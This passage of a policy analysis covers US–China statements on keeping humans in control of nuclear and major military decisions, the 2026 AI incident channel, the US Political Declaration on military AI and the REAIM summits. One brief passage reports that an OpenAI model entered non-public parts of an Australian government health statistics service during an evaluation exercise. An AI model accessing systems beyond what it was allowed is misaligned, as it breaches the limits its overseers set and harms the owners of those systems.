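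Most later assessments accept that the step was small. Vaddi, who worked on it, says he "wouldn't call it an agreement", but he counts getting the same sentence into both readouts as a win by the standards of US–China arms control. Ford calls the step "low-hanging fruit". AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would have considered handing over the most important decision of his life. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in its November assessment that governments have found automated launch relatively easy to disavow but have made no formal commitment to renounce it.

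The critics are largely right that the statement added little to existing policy. The United States had already promised more. China had not made the promise before, but no public evidence suggests that it planned to do otherwise. Supporters can reply that a shallow pledge may matter more as machines improve. In the ChinaTalk discussion, the host, Jordan Schneider, expects AI to outperform people at much of the intelligence and targeting work within five or ten years. McGuire thinks it will still be worth leaving the first decision with the president then, because doing so has so few drawbacks.

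Critics also complain that the statement directs attention to the wrong danger. SIPRI (2025) observed that AI capabilities had accelerated while nuclear governance stayed centred on keeping a human in the loop. AI Frontiers argues that governments should instead work on arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that shorten the time for decision. But a sentence in a readout takes little diplomatic effort, and Sullivan presented it as a foundation, so a better test is whether anyone built on it.

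Keeping the promise is also unusually safe. If China secretly automated its launch decision, the American president could still order retaliation from submarines that a faster Chinese launch would not have destroyed. In the worked example above, being the only restrained side would be no worse for the United States than mutual automation, so the threshold of trust falls from two-thirds to zero. China's automation would raise the risk of an accidental attack on the United States, but automating American forces would not reduce that risk. A state that doubts its forces could survive a first strike has more to fear, though far less from the rival's software than from its missiles. This helps to explain why two distrustful governments could make the statement without any inspection. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether pledges can hold where automation would give one side a real military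 advantage.

Probably neither government would know if the other broke the commitment. Vaddi says that to make it real, each would have to understand how the other is building AI into its forces, which is "obviously a well-kept secret". The Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its automatic retaliation system, secret throughout the Cold War, even though a hidden system deters nobody. The Lima statement provides for no notification, consultation or response to a breach. In that respect it resembles the agreements the United States made with Russia in 1994 and China in 1998 to stop aiming missiles at each other. Ford doubts that it would bind anyone once a nuclear war had begun and the only aim was to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles quickly. Automating that task would be inconsistent with the statement, he writes, but fidelity to it "might not be considered a high priority".

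The promise also came from an outgoing president. When a reporter asked whether the Trump team had given any assurance that it would carry the understanding forward, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

China and other nuclear powers have since used similar language. In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China called for all relevant weapon systems to be under human control, which is broader than what Xi affirmed in Lima. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Russia, in its report to the 2026 treaty conference, described human judgment as having a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. It is unclear how much the Lima statement influenced these positions. The Arms Control Association, which collects such statements, found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and were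 holding no active talks on how to implement or enforce the principle.

Perry World House is more hopeful about the prospects for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than about the record so far. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and its researchers doubt that anyone can rebuild that kind of arms control among three large nuclear powers. They see AI in nuclear forces as one of the few areas where Beijing might accept new measures. The next move between the US and China came in November 2026, when the US treasury secretary described an understanding that extended beyond nuclear weapons, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

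## The 2026 US–China understandings on AI and major military operations

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They first agreed to hold talks on AI, then set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. After Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. If he is right, they have extended the Lima statement's idea from nuclear weapons to conventional war, where automation offers a much larger military advantage.

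### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, writes Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The two governments had held one official round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Washington called those talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing was just as polite, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, as did the State Department post of one of the two officials who had led the American side. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without a dialogue.

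The Americans made a more specific proposal on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested that each government alert the other to AI incidents that affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out US controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the idea. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the AI discussions within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, so the officials discussing AI were largely the ones who negotiate tariffs.

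Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two items, but calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and gives the date of the next exchange as "in November".

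CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI, and that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, so Beijing's own text does not reflect the change in terms that Washington said Xi had accepted.

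The Chinese list also has a separate paragraph on the two armed forces, which agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It does not connect the memorandum to the AI dialogue. In September, neither list included a promise about how either military would use AI.

### What the incident channel could do

Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. He may have had in mind incidents like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese military network, Beijing would have had to judge whether Washington had ordered it.

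A message through the channel could help, but only if both sides use it reliably. In an invented example, Beijing detects an intrusion and thinks an attack as likely as an accident. Washington reports every accident at once, and after a deliberate attack it would falsely report an accident one time in five. A call then lowers the probability that the intrusion was an attack from 50 percent to about 17 percent, while silence raises it to 100 percent. If Washington reports only 40 percent of accidents in time, a call lowers the probability only to 33 percent, and silence raises it to 57 percent. If Beijing expects prompt reports and Washington is slow, Beijing may therefore treat an accident as an attack because no call came.

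Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the existing military hotline when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explains that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An automated exchange of cyberattacks could end before Chinese officials were ready to talk.

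EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the AI channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what a government should do after an alert. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, told ThePrint that results would probably be limited, but that having a place to share observations about AI incidents would be an important starting point.

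The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had not listed either subject. A week later, the day before the summit opened, the two governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

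### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the same day that they had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The military understanding became public on 20 November, when Bessent, who had just returned from Shenzhen, described it on CNBC. Lawder and Chiacu's report attributes it to him and cites no document.

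Bessent described the understanding in three ways, each with a different meaning. The table compares them with the Lima sentence and Xi's remark in Shenzhen, as Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported it in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Wording | Who published it | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lima, 2024) | Both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control |
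| Humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Bessent | Every military decision that advanced AI makes | Human involvement |
| SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Bessent | Major military actions | No autonomy |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Bessent | The launch of major operations | Human involvement |
| AI "always remains under human control" (Shenzhen) | Xinhua | AI in general | Human control |

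Xinhua's article does not mention military operations, so a reader who relied on it would not know that the leaders had reached any understanding about military force. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. This is a recommendation, whereas the article uses the word "agreed" for a plan to improve relations. The recommendation was not new, since the Chinese readout of the September meeting had already affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

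The omission does not mean that Beijing denied the understanding, since China's main readout of the Lima meeting also left out language that Beijing had accepted. Bessent's formula also requires less than China has already endorsed in public, so Beijing would have had little reason to refuse it. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control, with no exception for minor uses of force.

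Other evidence makes Bessent's account look less reliable. The White House had already claimed agreement on the term "super intelligence," which does not appear in the Chinese list. Bessent also had a motive to present the trip as a success. Administration officials had said in advance that there would be no announcements on tariff cuts, and he named the military understanding among the trip's major achievements. As Treasury secretary, he does not command the forces that would have to keep the promise.

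Bessent may have had a text in mind. He began the sentence about launching operations with "when it says that both sides agree", as though referring to a written summary, though he may only have been speaking loosely. The most likely explanation for all of this is that Xi said something in the meeting that an American official could fairly describe as agreement, but that, unlike in Lima, the two sides did not settle on a common sentence. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

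### How much force falls below the line

Bessent used his narrowest wording, on the launch of major operations, when he defended the understanding against doubts about competition. That version is also the easiest to keep. Its meaning depends on four terms he did not define.

A "major" operation could be one that uses many weapons, risks many lives, strikes the other country's territory or might lead to nuclear war. On most readings, neither a single drone firing at a patrol boat nor an automated system jamming a surveillance aircraft would qualify. Yet a clash between the United States and China might well begin with an incident of this size. A state could also evade a threshold based on size by dividing one large attack into many small ones. If "major" meant more than a hundred weapons, ten separate attacks with ninety weapons each would fall outside the rule.

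The second term is "operation". If a campaign lasts thirty days and involves 500 strikes a day, a rule about launching operations would require one human decision, while a rule about each strike would require 15,000. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 would easily have met Bessent's standard, because people planned and launched it. An autonomous weapon system that a commander activates as part of an approved campaign would also meet it.

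Requiring a human to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human control. Someone who types in an objective, watches a screen or receives a notification can be involved without deciding to use force or being able to stop it. One person, such as the leader who orders an invasion, also satisfies the phrase "a human being", so the understanding does nothing to protect a distributed human veto.

It is also unclear whether the promise covers all automation or only "SI", a term the leaders reportedly did not define. If SI means the most advanced models, the promise might not cover a loitering munition with a simple target-recognition program, even though it can choose whom to kill. Bessent's wording on launching operations avoids the problem because it does not mention SI, but the other two versions depend on the term.

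Neither country can yet launch a major conventional operation without thousands of people to load the ships, fly most of the aircraft and maintain the missiles. A promise to involve one person is therefore shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. It would become deeper only if a state acquired large uncrewed forces and software that could decide when to send them.

Even then, keeping the promise might put a state at little disadvantage. A major operation usually takes days or weeks to prepare, so a leader's approval adds little delay. In the worked example, if being the only restrained side is 1 point worse than mutual automation, instead of 4, the required confidence in the rival falls from two-thirds to one-third. Two governments that distrust each other could still have that much confidence. The exception is an attack with only minutes of warning, such as a missile barrage against a base,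 where a state might want to launch a large counterstrike at once. Automated defence against such a barrage would probably not break the understanding, because a supervising operator is "involved".

The decisions that are hardest to leave to people fall below the threshold of a major military operation. Reviewing 500 planned strikes a day for ten minutes each would take about 83 hours of work, which eleven officers on eight-hour shifts could do. Human control is harder when targets move, or when they appear after the weapon has lost contact with its operator. The US and China have made no public promise to each other about those cases, where fear of the rival's automation is strongest.

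### Competition over chips

Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and would not affect the race for AI supremacy. On Monday, 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent defended the restrictions in the same interview, saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks. He also said that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips.

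In a narrow sense he is right. A state can try to win a race while agreeing not to do one reckless thing, and a promise to keep a person involved in launching an operation doesn't depend on who has more chips. Schelling argued that rivals can share an interest in restraint without trusting each other. The September talks left chip controls aside, and the two governments still agreed on the incident channel.

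But the argument works only because the promise requires giving up so little. Before the September summit, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump said that month that "whoever wins AI wins". Leaders who believe this have a strong reason to automate first wherever automation might decide the contest. A Chinese official who takes the remarks seriously would doubt any American promise to give up real military advantage.

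An army needs computing power to run AI, so a country short of chips can automate less of its force and gains more from a rule that restrains both sides, while the leading country gives up more by accepting it. China could see the US chip restrictions as evidence that Washington wants a lasting lead, the stated aim of the June memorandum on AI in national security, rather than mutual restraint. Beijing has long argued that AI safety should not be a pretext for technological barriers. None of this breaches the Shenzhen understanding, but it makes a stricter version harder to agree.

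An oral understanding between two presidents is also consistent with Trump's attitude to rules, because it creates no regulator and gives no outsider a right to ask questions. In September he accepted the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). An agreement with definitions and inspections would be much closer to what he rejects.

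### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published two weeks before Shenzhen, classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which could reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that people should not judge them as arms control, because they would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no verification or enforcement.

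The classification changes what counts as success. An arms control agreement fails if the parties keep building the forbidden weapons, but a confidence-building measure can succeed while both sides build as fast as they can, provided they misread each other less often. By this standard, Washington's tightening of chip controls in the same season does not count against the incident channel, though it would be a serious objection if one side used the channel and nobody answered.

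Lonergan looks for guidance to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union also adopted measures of this kind while competing. She thinks the present rivalry and the nature of AI create new difficulties and opportunities. The 1963 direct link between Washington and Moscow suggests one difficulty. Each of those governments owned its missiles and could expect to know if one had been fired. With AI, the first people to notice an incident may work for a private company, as in the Australian case, and their government may know little more than the country affected. An American official who uses the new channel may have to admit that he does not yet know what happened.

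Private companies may also make cooperation easier. Perry World House says AI's commercial origins have left many standards and testing practices partly public, so governments can refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The same researchers think critics overstate the problem of rapid technical change, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. They think an agreement made now would cover capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months, which leaves time to define terms such as "involved".

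The Shenzhen understanding fits Lonergan's category less neatly than the dialogue does, because a promise not to launch a major operation without human involvement limits what a state may do with its forces, and a hotline does not. If the account is accurate, the understanding is a reciprocal pledge and a political commitment. It shares the weakness Lonergan identifies in the September measures, because the two sides have announced no way to check compliance and no consequence for a breach. The dialogue could partly fill this gap if American and Chinese officers used it to describe, even in general terms, who approves an operation and until what point that person can stop it. The United States expected human judgment to be on the agenda, though China had not said so publicly.

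### The red lines that experts proposed

*Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) had already offered a more precise alternative. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published it in September, before Xi's visit. Its American and Chinese authors, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, had both taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to AsiaOne, the dialogue's work helps to inform official discussions, but neither government has publicly endorsed the paper's proposals.

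Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack would then struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang proposes that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

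These limits depend on the target of an attack, while Bessent's depends on its size. A program that infiltrates a nuclear command network may affect only a handful of computers and cause no explosion or casualties, so few people would call it a major military operation. It could still convince the other side that a disarming strike was coming. Sisson's rule covers that case, but Bessent's formula may not. Her rule is also closer to what Schelling thought durable, since a nuclear command system is a different kind of target from an ordinary radar station, while "major" is a matter of degree. However, some systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so her rule would also need to define which targets it covers.

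The rule would require the two states to give up more than the Shenzhen formula would. Cyber defence is one of the areas where waiting for human approval does the most harm, and a government might want software that automatically counterattacks when an intruder enters its networks. In a scenario Jiang describes, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. Sisson's restriction would still let a state block intruders automatically. It would only bar machines from deciding to strike the most dangerous targets, which is worthwhile if both sides comply. Compliance would be hard to verify, however, because the victim of a cyberattack can see the intrusion but not whether a person approved it.

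Jiang also wants the two governments to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Shenzhen shows the need for a shared definition, because an American official spoke of humans being "involved" while Xi spoke of AI remaining under human control, and each phrase would allow some things that the other might forbid. Chinese officials have particular reason to want clarity about American practice. In the week that Brookings' proposals drew attention, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran.

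Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Lawder and Chiacu expect the main unresolved issues to be tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. The two governments could also use the summit to publish the Shenzhen understanding in matching words, as they did with the Lima sentence. If China's readout included a promise about military operations, the evidence for a reciprocal pledge would no longer depend on one American official's account.

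## The US Political Declaration on military AI

Alongside its talks with Beijing, the United States tried to set standards for military AI with any government willing to join. On 16 February 2023, at an international summit in The Hague, the State Department announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and issued a revised text that November. The declaration is a political commitment that covers in some detail how armed forces should build, test and run AI systems, but it contains very little about who decides to use force.

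### What endorsing states promised

The November text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, is two pages long and lists ten measures that states "should" take. The endorsing states also promise that they "will" implement these measures.

| Measure | What states should do | Bearing on human control of force |
|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt the measures | None directly |
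| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep military AI within international law | Indirect: lawyers can reject a weapon or limit its use |
| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems | Partial: people decide whether to field a weapon |
| D | Minimise unintended bias | None |
| E | Have relevant personnel take appropriate care | Indirect |
| F | Make methods, data and documentation open to audit by their own defence staff | None directly |
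| G | Train the people who use systems or approve their use | Direct: a person judges when to use a system |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Indirect: limits the tasks a machine may receive |
| I | Test systems throughout their lives and monitor those that keep learning | None directly |
| J | Build in safeguards, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | Direct: a misbehaving system can be stopped |

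Measures G and J come closest to requiring human control. G assumes that a person decides when to use a system, and covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without thinking. But it doesn't specify how much the person must decide. A commander could use good judgment in deploying an autonomous weapon system and still have no say over what it attacks hours later.

Paragraph J concerns stopping a system but does not require a person to stop it. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary on each paragraph, gives the example of AI software that monitors a space rocket and triggers its self-destruct system faster than a human controller could. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop the declaration, so his reading carries some weight. He and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser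 to the US Army, also point out that paragraph C covers development and deployment but not use. Senior officials therefore approve the weapon rather than each attack made with it.

A navy could follow all ten of the declaration's measures and still use a weapon that chooses its own targets. Suppose it wants an uncrewed boat that hunts and sinks enemy ships by itself. It would comply if lawyers reviewed the design, an admiral approved it, engineers tested it for a year, its operators took a course and the boat had an off switch.

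The declaration also covers much more than weapons, including systems for decision support, intelligence, recruitment, promotion and payroll, according to Steene and Jenks. That breadth explains some of the general wording, since a rule about approving strikes would not apply to payroll software. But the drafters could have added a separate rule for weapons, and the February text came closer to having one.

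### What Washington dropped to win support

The February 2023 text listed twelve practices, one of which repeated the 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep human control over nuclear decisions. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, called this clause the document's "one significant innovation". The note traced most of the other practices to principles that the Pentagon and NATO already had.

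The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) explains that many of the governments whose support the United States sought did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing on how to constrain them. Austria and Ireland, for example, endorsed the declaration and are parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, so for them, signing a rule on who may launch such weapons comes close to accepting that launching them is permissible.

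Deleting the clause probably mattered less than it seems. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States, Britain and France are known to have endorsed the declaration, and they had already made the same promise. The other endorsers had no nuclear weapons. Michael Depp, then at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, still thought the clause was worth pursuing elsewhere, above all among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. American officials pressed China and Russia on it separately, and the Lima statement followed.

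According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023), the February text called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard that the Pentagon applies to its own weapons. The November text also drops this phrase, though it keeps "appropriate care". This deletion attracted less notice, and Depp, who goes through the revisions in some detail, does not mention it. The declaration therefore sets a weaker standard of human judgment for its endorsers than American policy sets for American commanders.

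Most of the other edits came from negotiations over single words. The revision called steps to reduce bias "proactive" instead of "deliberate". States now had to make the methods and data behind a system transparent to their defence staff as well as auditable by them, and the text mentioned automation bias for the first time. Depp also reports that the revision dropped the promise to keep discussing implementation, but the November text contains such a promise.

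### Who endorsed it

In the eight months after the launch, no other government publicly endorsed the February text. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, counting the United States. The count was 46 twelve days later and 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024) reported 51 in January 2024, and the total reached 54 that March. The latest available count is 58, which Romansky's *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took from the State Department's page in May 2025. The declaration gained 22 endorsers from November 2023 to March 2024, but only about four in the next fourteen months.

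The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a press statement of 13 November, lists the 45 governments that had joined the United States by then, and neither China nor Russia is among them. Six months later Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the group "does not include China", according to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). There is no sign that either country joined afterwards. Claims that China endorsed the declaration may come from confusion with the call to action from the summit in The Hague, a separate text that China endorsed the same week the declaration was launched. The organisers had not invited Russia to the summit.

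When the declaration came out, DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations hoped it would attract more than "US+NATO+Five Eyes". It did, but only slightly. Of the 45 governments on the November list, 28 were NATO members, and Australia, Japan and South Korea were also American treaty allies. The other 14 included Singapore, Morocco, Malawi, Liberia and Libya. Dean said in 2024, fairly, that every UN regional group had a member on the list, but the list included almost none of the countries that the United States might have to fight.

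Some countries had not signed the declaration by March 2024 for reasons that had little to do with rivalry. They included Norway, a NATO member, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons.

### The follow-up and how it ended

The endorsers had promised to continue their discussions, and they did so for a year. On 19 and 20 March 2024 the State Department and the Pentagon held the first plenary at the University of Maryland, with delegates from 46 endorsing countries and 14 observer countries. The University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) records that South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands were among the countries that briefed the others on how they were applying the declaration's principles. The Pentagon presented its Responsible AI Toolkit, a public set of tools for checking systems against the Pentagon's own principles.

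The plenary also set up three working groups, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The United States and Bahrain led the assurance group, which covered the technical measures of defined uses, testing and safeguards, including the ability to shut a system off. Canada and Portugal led the accountability group, which covered training, documentation and appropriate care. Austria led the oversight group, which covered legal reviews, senior officials and bias. The two measures closest to human control, G and J, therefore went to different groups, and no group focused on human control itself.

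Officials wanted a plenary every year, hosted by other endorsers, with workshops and wargames in between. They planned the second plenary for 2025, but after Donald Trump returned to office "the process stopped", according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (February 2026). The article refers to the declaration's "discontinuance", but Washington does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement. The UN secretary-general still listed the declaration among state-led initiatives in June 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

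The administration has kept the declaration's language about responsible military AI but not its shared process. In October 2025 it told a UN committee that the United States sets "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI", and in the same speech it rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) does not mention the declaration. That autumn the United States also opposed a UN resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one a year earlier. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that, according to Just Security, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and requires only that the use of AI be lawful.

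The other endorsers could have carried on without the United States, since the text gives it no special role, but there is no sign that they did. The commitment had one sponsor and depended on that sponsor's interest, which lasted about two years.

### Aligning allies and reassuring rivals

The officials who ran the process defended it as a way to change what armed forces do. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that it was "not just a piece of paper" and was meant to help states meet the standards they had endorsed. Allies that expect to fight together have practical reasons to want each other to meet those standards. Depp suggests that the United States should give priority to countries where it hopes to base autonomous systems, such as the Philippines, because a host that considers the systems unsafe may refuse to work with them.

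Sofia Romansky, an analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, considers meetings of this kind confidence-building measures in themselves, because they give governments a common vocabulary and a habit of explaining what they are doing. She thinks exchanges of information can build confidence even without verification. She concedes that deep cooperation between rival states remains limited, and her table of initiatives lists the declaration's participants as "Western allies" of the United States.

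Critics reply that the declaration required no concessions from the United States, and the drafting history supports them by showing that Washington asked other states to adopt what it already did. The February clause on bias repeated a Pentagon principle almost word for word, and Steene and Jenks illustrate the senior oversight measure with reviews that a Pentagon directive already required. Depp, who supports the declaration, warns that talking only to governments that already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm".

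However, complying would take a good deal of work for a government with no legal reviews or testing programme for military AI. One American official told Breaking Defense that the plenary had already been useful because it made governments work out which of their agencies should attend. That is a small gain, and the official had an interest in reporting it. There is no public evidence that any endorser altered or cancelled a weapon because of the declaration.

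On the day of the launch, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association objected that a state could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity". The association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) correctly noted that nothing enforces the text, but the bigger problem is identifying a violation. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Even the promise to publish information about implementation covers only "appropriate information", and each state judges what that is.

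An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the February text an attempt to "radically undermine" the effort to negotiate one. The United States opposes a binding treaty, and a voluntary alternative suits that position. But governments could endorse the declaration and still want more. Austria, for example, led the declaration's working group on oversight while also sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons.

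The declaration does not make American restraint easier for a rival to believe in, because its measures allow a state to drop the human approval step. Even if Beijing knew for certain that the United States was following all ten measures, it would have no reason to expect more restraint. A rival would also learn little through the declaration's channels for information, because only a state's own defence staff can audit its systems under measure F, and the endorsing states held their discussions in private.

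China might still benefit without signing anything, because well-tested American weapons that someone can switch off are less likely to attack a Chinese ship by mistake. The United States benefits too, so it has reason to test its weapons whatever China does. The same is true of China and its own weapons, and this is the best argument for spreading such standards as widely as possible. But the argument only concerns accidents, and doesn't help a government that fears losing to a faster opponent.

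Testing and review delay a weapon's entry into service, which matters more to a government in a hurry than to one that already has a lead. The Biden administration spoke of "responsible speed" and could treat the delay as modest, since American forces already accepted it. Once a new administration wanted to move faster, the declaration no longer simply described what Washington was doing, and the meetings ended without any visible penalty. This shows how little held the arrangement together when American priorities changed, though it does not prove that the United States has broken any of the measures.

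The European Leadership Network's *What does global military AI governance need* notes that the declaration remains open to new endorsers, whereas governments could endorse the Hague call to action only at the time. Dean said that Washington would welcome constructive contributions from any country. But by then China would have been joining a declaration that the United States had written, and whose endorsers were mostly US allies and had been convened on US soil. Beijing's endorsement of the call to action suggests that it did not object to every voluntary text on military AI, and that it may have cared who else backed a text.

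## The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) to bring governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a voluntary text. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The United States also endorsed the text from Seoul in September 2024, but China did not, and neither country endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

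| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsing states | 57 or 58 | 61 to 63 | 35 at the close, later 45 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| People and the use of force | Responsibility and oversight | Measures relating to "judgement and control" | Judgement, and "appropriate" involvement |
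| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control and involvement | Nothing |

### What each text covers

Endorsers of the 2023 REAIM Call to Action promised to work to ensure that people "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. They also reiterated the importance of human oversight, bearing in mind people's limited time and capacity. None of the document's 25 short paragraphs contains the phrase "human control". Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control. A court can hold a commander responsible for a swarm of drones that he launched and could not recall, even though nobody controlled the swarm after launch.

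The endorsers also recognised that a military which adopts AI too slowly may put itself at a disadvantage, and that one which adopts it before enough testing may cause accidental harm. Human rights experts complained at the time that the text was not legally binding and did not address AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

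The Seoul summit came closer to a pledge on human control. In the Blueprint for Action, from REAIM (2024), governments acknowledged the need for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI, including measures that "relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". No other passage in the three texts deals with human control of force in general, and the wording is loose enough to cover a rule that an officer must approve the launch of an autonomous weapon system but none of its attacks. Spain's Foreign Ministry later summarised the Seoul outcome as ensuring "meaningful human control", a stronger phrase that the Blueprint does not contain. The endorsers also agreed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, so a government could endorse the Blueprint without accepting any delay to its weapons.

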